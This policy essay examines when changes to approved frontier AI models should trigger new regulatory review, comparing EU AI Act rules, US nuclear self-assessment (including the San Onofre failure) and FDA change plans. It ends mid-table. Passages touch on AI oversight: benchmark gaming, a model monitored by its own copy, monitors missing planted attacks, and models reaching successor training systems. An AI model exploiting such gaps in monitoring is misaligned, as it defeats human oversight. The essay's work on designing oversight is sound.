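Like new tools and scaffolding, extra computation at the time of use adds nothing to the training total, so a compute trigger can miss its effects. A model uses about two operations per active weight for each token it writes, so a model with a trillion active weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If the developer lets it make 1,000 attempts at a problem and write a million tokens in each, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. With a million times more computation, the model may solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yet even if a regulator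 counted all of this computation as training, it would be only 0.002% of 10²⁶ FLOP.

One response is to name these changes in the rule. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. Examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computation when the model is used. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. This is the strongest change trigger in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, although the developer still judges whether the change is material and doesn't have to wait for the regulator's answer.

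Another option is to test at fixed intervals. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests every three months, partly to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools that a compute count would miss. In 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The EU code calls for an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Scheduled tests catch changes that nobody thought to list, including new techniques that outsiders invent. But with a six-month interval, a developer could add a dangerous tool the day after a test and use it for almost six months before the next one.

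A regulator could also build a margin into the approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. Evaluators could give the model better tools and more attempts than the developer plans to offer, and approve it only up to the level tested. Minor improvements would then need no new decision. This seems the most practical of the three replies for an approval regime, provided that the approval states the tools and computation used in testing, so that others can tell when the developer has used up the margin.

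### Capability measured

A capability trigger treats a change as material when the new version can do something the approved one couldn't. It is closer to the regulator's concern than a compute trigger, and it can catch abilities added by a new tool as easily as those added by a new training run. But it can only be applied to a working model, so it can't stop the training that produced the ability.

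Most developers' safety frameworks rely on such triggers. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often depended on words like "severe" that have no measurable meaning, so a regulator that borrowed them would struggle to prove that a developer had crossed one. Most frameworks also left the response open, with phrases such as "may consider". The scores measure only written commitments, and a company could behave better or worse than it scored.

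Some thresholds also move as other models improve. The AI Act's most demanding class covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission doesn't read this as a fixed level. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. A relative test may help a law keep up with the frontier, but it is a poor way to judge whether a change is material, because a model could become twice as dangerous without standing out if rival models had too.

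The EU code also lets developers avoid some duties, including outside evaluation and some of the six-monthly updates, for models that are *similarly safe or safer* than a reference model whose risks the developer already has grounds to accept. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light tests, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also have no reason to expect new ways for the model to cause harm, and must know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk.

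An approval regime would need something like this, or every minor release would get the same scrutiny as a new flagship. The quick tests are the weak point because developers may train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks, or a model may gain an ability that none of the chosen benchmarks covers. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping some tests secret and occasionally running the full set on a model whose developer claimed the relief.

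### Use or access altered

The AI Act has a more developed change rule for systems it calls high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, education or medical devices. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider may do the assessment itself.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. Recital 128 cites a new operating system or software architecture as a change that may affect compliance. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning after sale if the provider planned and assessed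 those changes in advance.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, draws the line by whether the system is still the one that passed. His example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds rules to protect older patients and changes how it explains its decisions. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree because the new explanations are useless to them.

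In Ferrario's framework, a system remains the same only if its function, the standards it must meet and its performance against them stay the same. The new fairness rules and explanations would therefore make it a different system unless the provider had planned for them. This shows why accuracy alone is a bad trigger. The framework is harder to apply to a frontier model because nobody can list all of the model's functions or the standards for each.

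Borderline cases are common even for narrower systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the software to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer applies the software to every job it advertises, retrains it on the latest year of applications or lowers the score needed for an interview, or if the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

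CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to write the first assessment. If it covers every job and every routine retraining, fewer later changes will count as unforeseen, which spares the provider later assessments. But breadth can also bring more duties at the start. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance would treat a broadly presented system as high-risk if its provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

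The transition rules instead give companies a reason to avoid significant redesigns of old systems, even redesigns that would make them safer. Mayer Brown reports that the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and will generally cover systems already in service only if their design changes significantly.

None of this transfers directly to a general-purpose assistant. CERRE notes that such systems generally have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. In its example, a provider adds planning and tools to an assistant, which then starts contributing to high-risk tasks although no one deployed it for them. A rule about changes of purpose is hard to apply here because nobody chose a new purpose.

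An AI system's permissions are easier to record than its purposes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider's first task is to list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An approval could include such a list and require new approval for any addition. But a developer could write "internal company systems" in the application and connect the model to its training cluster a month later without adding to the list, so the list would have to name the systems that matter most.

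A list also won't show how an agent behaves with the permissions it already has. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts untraceably while they run can't currently meet the Act's requirements. For these agents, the regulator would need records of both the agent's behavior and its developer's changes.

### Safeguards altered

Developers can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, for example by removing a filter, letting the model act without human confirmation or ending monitoring for misuse. An approval requirement triggered by changes to safeguards can apply before any of these changes takes effect, because the developer has to plan them.

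A version record shows that a filter has changed, but judging the effect requires attack tests. How the developer reports the results also matters. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a faster replacement blocks 95%. The developer could describe this as a four-point drop, even though five times as many dangerous requests would get through. A rule should therefore measure a safeguard's failure rate.

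Safeguards can also become less effective without the developer changing them. Stelling and colleagues note that new attacks or better scaffolding may make new protections necessary even when a model's capabilities stay constant. A trigger based only on edits will miss this, which is another reason to repeat tests at intervals.

The Commission ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in the AI Act's most demanding class, so promising good filters doesn't keep a model out of the class, and removing them later doesn't change its status. But if a regulator approves a model partly because of a filter, the approval should name the filter and the failure rate it must stay under. The developer should be free to strengthen the filter immediately, because waiting for permission to fix a security hole would do more harm than good.

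### Letting developers define the trigger

California's SB 53 extends its reporting duty to "substantially modified" models and requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law doesn't set a percentage or test score for making that decision. As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. Illinois also relies on published frameworks and reports, and requires an annual audit whether or not the model has changed.

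This flexibility is reasonable when the law requires only a report. Developers know their systems better than legislators do, and the public can criticize a definition that is too narrow. It would be a serious weakness in a law that required approval. A company could define "substantially modified" to mean only a new pre-training run, and then expand a model's tools, permissions and reinforcement learning without seeking approval. The pending House bill would require review of substantially modified models, so its sponsors would need to define the phrase.

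A law could set two thresholds for changes to frontier models, a lower one that requires notice to the regulator and a higher one that requires its permission. The notices would help the regulator see whether developers were clustering changes just below the permission threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a similar threshold for notifying users, since reporting every change would overwhelm them. They observe that a change can fall within the limits of the EU assessment and still alter how people should rely on a system.

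### Tying the trigger to the reasons for approval

Another trigger in the Commission's guidelines gets less attention than the one-third test but would suit an approval regime better. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model doesn't belong in the most demanding class. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again if any fact behind that decision changes substantially. The Commission can then reverse the decision.

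The same principle could govern approvals. Suppose a regulator lets 200 employees use a model because it could not complete the attacks in a set of cyberattack tests, had no access to the training cluster and ran behind a particular monitor. A change to any of those facts would be material, however little compute it took, while a new writing style would not be. The developer would also have less room to argue about what "substantial" means, because the approval would list the facts it relied on.

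The method depends on the regulator knowing why it approved the system. If it overlooks a fact that makes the system safe, the developer can change that fact without breaching anything. Compute and calendar triggers are a useful backstop because they bring the system back for review even when nobody has identified a particular danger.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a rule requires permission for any change that raises a risk score by more than 15%. Banking supervisors use percentage thresholds for changes to banks' risk models, while American nuclear rules ask in words whether a change raises the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. A developer makes ten changes, each of which raises the score by 8%. If the rule compares each version with the one before, all ten pass. The combined increase is

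1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16

so the risk score has more than doubled without a single request for permission. With changes of 14.9% each, it would have quadrupled.

If the rule compares each version with the last approved baseline, the second change exceeds the 15% limit, because 1.08² ≈ 1.17, and the developer must request approval before making it. If the regulator approves, that version becomes the new baseline and the fourth change triggers the next request. The regulator would make five decisions over the ten changes, and the system would never run more than 15% above a version the regulator had approved.

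Five approvals could still raise the score to 2.16 times its starting value if the regulator found each further 17% increase tolerable. The regulator should therefore also set a ceiling that no series of approvals can exceed, or compare each proposed version with the original before deciding.

Comparing each version with a fixed baseline also helps with measurement error. An 8% rise on a test of dangerous abilities may be hard to distinguish from chance, so a developer could honestly report no change after each of ten such rises. Together, the ten rises would roughly double the score, and a developer comparing the latest version with the baseline would be much less likely to miss that.

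The one-third test has no such protection when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the model from the earlier example, its total training compute rises by 90%, but none of them crosses the threshold. The Commission gives no rule for adding up their contributions. The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems is better designed here because it refers back to the initial assessment.

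Changes can also add up across systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anesthetic doses and watch for patients getting worse. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients, and the provider had planned for it, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the other two were tested on scores from the old version, and their performance may fall even though they haven't changed. A developer that uses one model to monitor another or filter its output faces the same problem. The baseline should then cover the connected models, and the developer should test them together.

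All of this requires the developer to keep the approved version in working order, including its tools, settings and safeguards. Tests improve, so a score from last year's test can't be compared with one from this year's. If the approved version still runs, evaluators can give it and the current version the same new test and measure the total change since approval.

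## Letting the developer judge its own changes

At American nuclear plants, the plant's owner usually decides whether a change needs the regulator's approval. A federal rule from 1962 lets owners alter a licensed reactor without asking the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if they first check the change against a set of criteria and record their reasoning. AI developers could assess their own changes in much the same way. The rule has a long record to learn from, including an expensive failure at the San Onofre plant in California.

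### How the nuclear rule works

Before a reactor can operate, its owner gives the NRC a *final safety analysis report*. It describes the plant, the limits on its operation and the accidents the owner has analyzed, such as a broken steam line or a loss of cooling water. The report serves as the approved baseline, and the owner has to keep it up to date. The license also contains *technical specifications*, which are operating limits that the owner can't change without the NRC's approval.

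Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes to the equipment, procedures and safety calculations that the report describes. It involves five steps:

1. In screening, the owner's staff check whether a proposal could adversely affect a safety function, the way operators control it, or the analysis showing that it will work. If not, the owner may go ahead.
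2. If it could, they write an evaluation against eight criteria. A single "yes" means that the owner must apply for a license amendment and wait for the answer.
3. The owner keeps the evaluation, for as long as the license lasts if the plant itself has changed and for five years if only a procedure has.
4. At least every 24 months, the owner sends the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation.
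5. Every three years, NRC inspectors examine a sample of the owner's decisions.

The owner needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analyzed, or the likelihood that important safety equipment will malfunction (two criteria);
- more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident or malfunction (two criteria);
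- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from a calculation method that the report uses to establish the plant's safety.

Owners carry out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 nationwide, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), a report on San Onofre by the NRC's inspector general. Roughly 99% of proposals are therefore never evaluated against the eight criteria. The rule doesn't require owners to document those screenings, although industry guidance tells them to keep some record.

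The rule doesn't define "minimal" numerically, although industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 gives some numerical limits. The NRC revised the rule in 1999 to permit increases slightly more than negligible. In *Plans for Final Rule*, Travers (1999) told the commissioners that their staff had tried and failed to find a value that would work for every accident. He added that in evaluations without numbers, nobody could in practice tell a minimal increase from a negligible one.

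The rule also does little to stop small changes from adding up, because the owner judges each new change against a safety report that already includes earlier changes the owner made on its own judgment.

### How the NRC judges an amendment

When an owner does ask, the NRC applies the considerations that govern a first license, as far as they are relevant. Section 50.92, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of amendment*, adds a test for "no significant hazards consideration". An amendment passes if operating the plant under it would not:

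- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident already analyzed;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

This test determines which procedure the NRC follows, not whether the change is safe enough. If an amendment fails it, the NRC must give notice before acting and, as Travers explains, must finish any hearing it grants before issuing the amendment. An owner can therefore make some changes without approval, others after a fairly quick approval, and the most serious ones only after the public has had a chance to object. An AI law could use the same three levels, so that needing permission wouldn't always mean a long delay.

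The NRC must also be "particularly sensitive" to requests with irreversible consequences, such as a large increase in the radiation a plant emits. Publishing a model's weights would be an obvious equivalent.

### What the NRC proposed to change in 2026

The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would make two changes to section 50.59. As of July 2026, neither change was in the section's text.

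The first would let owners use a *probabilistic risk assessment* to show that a change would make accidents and malfunctions no more than minimally more likely. This is a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core or cause a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application, and the model would have to cover the proposed change. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and its layers of backup protection. This option would not affect the other six criteria.

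The second would relax the criterion on calculation methods. Owners can currently adjust a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and can switch to another method if the NRC has approved it for the intended use. The proposal would also let an owner make other method changes under a program for checking the credibility of its models, once the NRC had approved that program for the method in question. The NRC would review the program instead of each model.

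The NRC argues that the current rule discourages owners from replacing old methods with more accurate ones. AI regulators would face a similar problem, since a developer shouldn't need months of review to retire an obsolete test. The numerical option is harder to borrow because it depends on decades of work on how reactor parts fail, and nobody has a comparable model of how frontier AI causes harm.

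### San Onofre

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 started commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. Each had two steam generators, heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils the water around them. The tubes also form a barrier against the release of radioactive steam. By the early 2000s the generators were wearing out, although the plant's licenses ran until 2022. The plant's operator, Southern California Edison, planned to replace all four for about $680 million and hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build them.

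In June 2006, Edison told the NRC that it intended to make the replacement under section 50.59. The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each weighed 23.6 tons more and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tube material and the bars that limited vibration also differed. Edison's screening identified three changes for full evaluation, all in calculation methods. In that evaluation, Edison marked the seven criteria on physical changes "N/A" and answered "no" to the one on methods. It concluded that it didn't need an amendment, and installed the generators between September 2009 and February 2011.

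On January 31, 2012, operators detected a leak in Unit 3 and shut it down. Inspectors found one leaking tube and unexpected wear on many others, some of which had been rubbing against each other. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, which meant they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2, already closed for refueling, also had unexpected wear. Neither unit ran again, and in June 2013 Edison announced it would close both permanently.

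The cause was a design mistake, which an inspection report by the NRC (2013) traced to FIT-III, the computer model Mitsubishi used to predict how water and steam would flow around the tubes. Edison's staff repeatedly questioned the model and its results but eventually accepted the design. Mitsubishi's own consultants also raised concerns, and the company didn't rigorously evaluate all of them. The mistake caused a type of wear never seen before in this kind of generator.

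The inspector general found that the NRC had missed an opportunity in 2009, when three inspectors reviewed Edison's use of the rule. They examined 8 evaluations, 15 screened-out changes and 12 plant modifications. At the national average, two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings in three years. The sample included the new generators, but the inspector who handled them was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on the documents and found nothing wrong.

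The inspector general's staff later compared Edison's screening with the safety report that had been available to those inspectors, and found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that the screening didn't list. NRC experts who reviewed the documents at the inspector general's request found unsupported conclusions, including a claim that the new materials were "a vast improvement". Edison had also replaced one stress-analysis program with another without discussing whether the NRC had approved the new one for that purpose. After the leak, inspectors decided that this change hadn't needed an amendment because other plants had used the program in "similar" applications, although the rule refers to approval for the "intended" application.

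FIT-III itself did not trigger the criterion on methods, for a different reason. According to one inspector, the safety report had never described a method for modeling the flow in the original generators, so Edison had no approved method on record to depart from.

### What the failure shows about self-assessment

The faulty design was connected to the decision not to ask permission, because once Edison had accepted the flow calculations, it had no reason to report that the new generators were more likely to malfunction. When a company relies on the same wrong belief to build something and to assess it, the assessment won't reveal the error. An AI developer that overestimates its monitoring software will deploy it and also conclude in its evaluation that it works.

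A regulator may notice what a company can't, because the regulator also sees other companies' work. Edison's design criteria allowed for steam to make up 95% of the flow in part of the generator. A former NRC regional administrator told the inspector general that no other plant exceeded 90%, and that reviewers of an amendment would have asked why this one was different. An AI regulator could likewise notice that one developer's filter had undergone far fewer tests than competitors' filters.

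Edison's staff had raised the right doubts, but the company resolved them internally. An AI rule could require each evaluation to include any serious objections from the developer's staff and the reasons for overruling them. This would take little effort and would help inspectors decide where to look first.

Prior approval might not have caught the flaw at San Onofre. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office doubted that an amendment review would have found the problem, and so did a deputy regional administrator, who said the NRC might have accepted the model's output. The former regional administrator, however, called the generators "basically unlicensable". Officials also disagreed on whether the rule had required an amendment. One believed in hindsight that it had, the leader of the team that investigated the leak believed it hadn't, and the acting head of the reactor office said the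 records were too incomplete to tell.

One failure doesn't show that the whole system is flawed. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under section 50.59, while six replacements followed an amendment. A former head of the reactor office said the other replacements hadn't caused problems, and that a review of 12 years of inspections had produced only 138 findings, all of low safety significance. This is good evidence that most of the engineering was sound, but weaker evidence that owners were applying the rule correctly, because inspectors saw so few of their decisions.

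The plant's other protections also worked. Operators detected the leak and shut the reactor down, and the former head of the reactor office said no consequential release left the site. Self-assessment is easier to tolerate when a mistake triggers an alarm and a safe shutdown. A developer that wrongly gives a model access to its training systems may get no such warning. This is probably the strongest reason to give AI developers less discretion than nuclear plant owners.

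NRC (2015) described a staff review of the agency's response that covered eight topics and discussed 17 actions. The NRC kept section 50.59.

### The eight criteria rewritten for AI

The table below is only an illustration. It adapts the nuclear criteria to a frontier model, and no law or agency uses it.

| Nuclear criterion | Question for the AI developer | Example of a change that would need permission |
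|---|---|---|
| Accident becomes more frequent | Does the change more than minimally raise the chance of a harmful event already analyzed? | Further training that lets the model complete cyberattacks it previously failed |
| Malfunction becomes more likely | Does it make a safeguard more than minimally likelier to fail? | A cheaper filter that misses more dangerous requests |
| Accident has worse consequences | Would an event already analyzed do more damage? | Giving a coding agent access to customer records |
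| Malfunction has worse consequences | Would the failure of a safeguard do more damage? | Ending the human review that backs up an automatic monitor |
| New type of accident | Could the model cause harm in a way nobody analyzed? | Connecting the model to laboratory equipment |
| Malfunction with a new result | Could a safeguard fail in a way nobody analyzed? | Using a copy of the model to monitor it, so that both might fail together |
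| Barrier limit exceeded or altered | Does the change exceed or move a limit fixed in the approval? | Raising the maximum permitted score on a test of cyberattack ability |
| Departure from an approved method | Does it replace a test that the approval relied on? | Testing with 10 attempts per task instead of 100 |

Suppose a developer wants to replace the program that monitors a coding agent with a cheaper one. The approval relied on the monitor, so the change goes to a full evaluation. In a test with 200 planted attacks, the old monitor missed four and the new one missed six. The measured failure rate rose by half, but a difference of two could easily be chance, so the developer might honestly report no more than a minimal increase. With 20,000 attacks and the same rates, the monitors would miss 400 and 600, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

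A rule that lets developers make this judgment should therefore specify how much testing they must do before answering "no". Otherwise, the less a developer tests, the easier it will be to find no increase.

### Safety cases in place of a list of accidents

All eight nuclear criteria refer to the safety report. This works because the report lists particular accidents and describes how the plant would respond to each. Frontier AI has no agreed list of this kind, so a developer can't say whether a change makes an analyzed accident more likely. The criterion on new types of accident is also useless if "cyberattack" counts as a single type, because attacks on a hospital and on a power grid would then be the same type of accident.

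The usual proposal is to replace the list with a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four parts:

- The scope specifies the system, who can use it, its safeguards and the assumptions behind the argument.
- The objectives state how safe the system must be.
- The arguments explain why it meets them.
- The evidence supports the arguments.

The reader is supposed to treat the system as unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

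One sketch of a safety case covers a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and is open to anyone with a free account. The developer aims to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. It argues that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and its evidence includes capability tests and outside attempts to make the model misbehave.

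The scope leaves room for a year of expected improvement from better scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training of up to 10% of the original compute. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. For this model, the training limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of what another company could add under the European Commission's one-third test. Unlike that test, the limit would also apply to the original developer.

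Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only to show what a safety case might look like, but it would make a good baseline because it gives the developer written assumptions to check each change against. It could also be used at other stages, such as when deciding whether to continue a training run.

One weakness is that the developer writes the list. Two companies could analyze different dangers, so the same change might be material at one and routine at the other. A company could also leave out a danger and then never have to consider whether its changes made that danger worse. San Onofre's safety report had this kind of gap because it omitted the flow model. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing a minimum set of harms that every safety case must cover, and adding to it after incidents.

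It is also becoming harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. After the intrusions of July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that its strongest models can't break into a computer network. It would have to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They also report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, though most practitioners consider them effective.

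*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is more critical. Written from the field of safety assurance, where engineers have used safety cases for decades, it argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI versions mostly justify a deployment after the model is finished. The paper draws a comparison with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development and not merely because they pass their tests.

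They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision. They think research that neglects risk management during development could lead to this, though they praise the rigor of the tests and don't accuse AI researchers of intending it.

A safety case that shows only that a finished model passed its tests is of little help in approving changes, because almost any change could invalidate it and the developer cannot tell which changes matter without running the tests again. A case that explains why the model is safe is more useful. For example, if the case relies on the developer having removed material on biological weapons from the training data, adding new biology data would obviously need attention, while a new writing style might not.

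Their remedy may be only partly available for AI. Aircraft engineers understand how a thicker blade affects an engine, but AI developers often can't say which training decisions made a model behave well. For now, an AI safety case will probably have to rely on tests more than Feakins and colleagues would like. An AI version of section 50.59 should then require developers to repeat the relevant tests after a change, because a written argument won't be enough to show that the old results still apply.

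### Signs that self-assessment is failing

A regulator can look for warning signs without repeating every evaluation. The simplest sign is a developer that almost never refers changes to the regulator. Most changes are minor, so a low referral rate doesn't prove there is a problem, but rates should be broadly similar across companies that do similar work. The regulator could then have its own staff reassess a random sample of the changes that the developer screened out. This requires a record of every screening, which the nuclear rule doesn't require. AI developers should be able to keep one at low cost, because most of their changes pass through software that already logs them.

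Another sign is an evaluation that the developer wrote after making its decision. Edison announced in 2006 that it would use section 50.59, but the official version of its evaluation dates from September 18, 2009, the month installation began. Earlier versions existed, so the dates don't show that Edison worked backward from its conclusion. But by September 2009 the company had bought the generators, and its staff would have found it very hard to answer "yes" to any of the criteria. An AI developer will feel similar pressure after paying for a long training run. It should therefore evaluate the change twice, first from the plan before it spends the money, and again from test results before it puts the new version to use.

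Baselines can also change without anyone evaluating the change. At San Onofre, inspectors found that Edison had made many changes to the old steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety report. By contrast, the report did describe the 14 methods missing from the screening. The NRC was poorly placed to notice either problem. In a sample of 21 updated safety reports from various plants, its project managers had reviewed only five within the required 90 days and had taken more than a year to review nine. Two managers told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that these reviews were a low priority.

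The NRC specialist who checked Edison's documents after the leak confirmed that the safety report matched the evaluation. He didn't check whether the evaluation covered every change in the report, which would have exposed the methods it left out. AI regulators should make both checks. They could compare a developer's approved prompts, filters, permissions and weights with the current ones, and ask for the evaluation behind every difference. They should also compare successive versions of the safety case, since Zhu found that companies often don't announce changes to their safety policies.

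Finally, a regulator can remove some changes from self-assessment. The former regional administrator thought that replacing any major component of a reactor's cooling system should require an amendment, whatever the owner's evaluation concluded. An AI law could do the same for publishing a model's weights, ending the monitoring of a model used internally, or giving a model access to the systems that train its successor. A mistake about any of these could be impossible to reverse, and these changes are probably rare enough for a regulator to examine each one.

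## Approving a plan of changes in advance

At San Onofre, the plant's owner finished its evaluation after it had already bought the new generators. A regulator can prevent this by settling in advance which changes a company may make and which tests those changes must pass. The FDA does this for medical devices that contain AI by reviewing a predetermined change control plan together with the device.

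The FDA introduced the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The agency issued detailed guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part plan, which IMDRF (2026), an international forum of device regulators, also describes. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials stressed that the plans are optional. A company without one applies for permission before each significant change.

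### What a device plan contains

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in lung scans. It wants to retrain the software on new scans every six months and make it work with another brand of scanner. Its plan would have three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the company expects afterwards. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and states whether they will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
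2. The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks, known as acceptance criteria.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The FDA recommends keeping the list short and specific, with a test for each item. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. The agency also thinks most changes to a device's *indications* (the conditions and patients it is for) would be too hard to judge in advance. The plan could therefore include retraining the lung software on more scans of the same kind, but not teaching it to diagnose heart disease.

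The company must keep its test scans away from the people and software doing the training, or the results would look better than they should. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version.

### When a change fails its tests

If the plan requires the lung software to find 92% of tumors and a retrained version finds 90%, the company has to record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged test file. The exception is reasonable, but a company that has paid for the retraining has an incentive to attribute the failure to an unrelated cause.

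The company can still apply for permission to use the 90% version. It can't just lower the pass mark, because most changes to the plan also need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If it departs from the plan and releases the update anyway, the device will generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

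Two other features would be worth copying for AI. For devices in the FDA's strictest approval process, the agency must reject a plan if the manufacturer's quality controls don't meet the legal standard. An AI regulator could likewise refuse plans from developers that keep poor records of their changes. The second feature applies to the many devices that reach the market because their manufacturers show they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer of the new one must compare it with the version that the FDA reviewed, so changes that only a manufacturer has checked can't become the standard for the next product.

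A regulator can also approve a product but reject its plan of changes. According to *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December 2024 text by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA may approve a device once the manufacturer withdraws a plan whose problems it can't resolve.

### The four tiers for approved drugs

Drug companies also change their products after approval, usually by altering how they make them. In a 1999 notice on govinfo, the FDA explained that some changes are much more likely than others to affect safety or effectiveness, and that only the riskier ones need approval first. The current rule, 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), has four tiers. The AI examples in the table are only illustrations.

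| Filing | When the company may sell the changed drug | Drug example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval, for changes with substantial potential for harm | After the FDA approves | A new inactive ingredient | Giving a model access to the systems that train its successor |
| Notice with a waiting period, for moderate potential | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | Equipment of a different design for making a protein drug, if the process stays the same | Replacing a monitor with a new design that did equally well in tests |
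| Notice with immediate effect, for categories the FDA has named | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | A stronger warning on the label | Tightening a filter against dangerous requests |
| Annual report, for minimal potential | Immediately | Less of an ingredient that only affects color | Changing the layout of a model's answers |

The top tier would have covered the poisonous liquid of 1937, a familiar drug in a new solvent. Even in the lowest tier, the company must assess a manufacturing change before selling the drug.

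During the 30-day wait, the FDA can tell the company that information is missing or that the change needs prior approval. If it does neither, the company may go ahead. The FDA can still reject the change later and order the company to stop selling the affected drug, so it is less serious for the FDA to miss the deadline than it was under the 1938 drug law. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch back to an earlier version, but it would be useless for published weights, which the developer can't recall.

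The rule also lets a company submit a protocol with tests and acceptance criteria for a type of manufacturing change. If the FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may move to a lower tier. But if the FDA has serious questions about the integrity of the data behind a drug's approval, changes to that drug need prior approval, even if they would otherwise qualify for a lower tier. AI developers that misreport test results should also need prior approval for changes to their systems.

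### An invented plan for monthly updates

The following plan and its numbers are invented for illustration. The plan covers a coding assistant that runs on the developer's servers. A regulator has approved one version of the assistant, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

The developer may release one post-training update a month for twelve months, within these limits:

- An update may improve coding, writing or the refusal of dangerous requests. The training data may not include material on attacking computer systems or on laboratory work with pathogens.
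- Each update may use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the original training compute. All updates together may use up to 1.8 × 10²⁵, or 6%, including training runs that the developer discards.
- The model gets no new tools, permissions or types of user. The developer may strengthen its filters but not weaken them.

Every update must pass all five tests before anyone uses it outside the test environment.

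| Test | Result for the approved version | Pass mark for an update |
|---|---|---|
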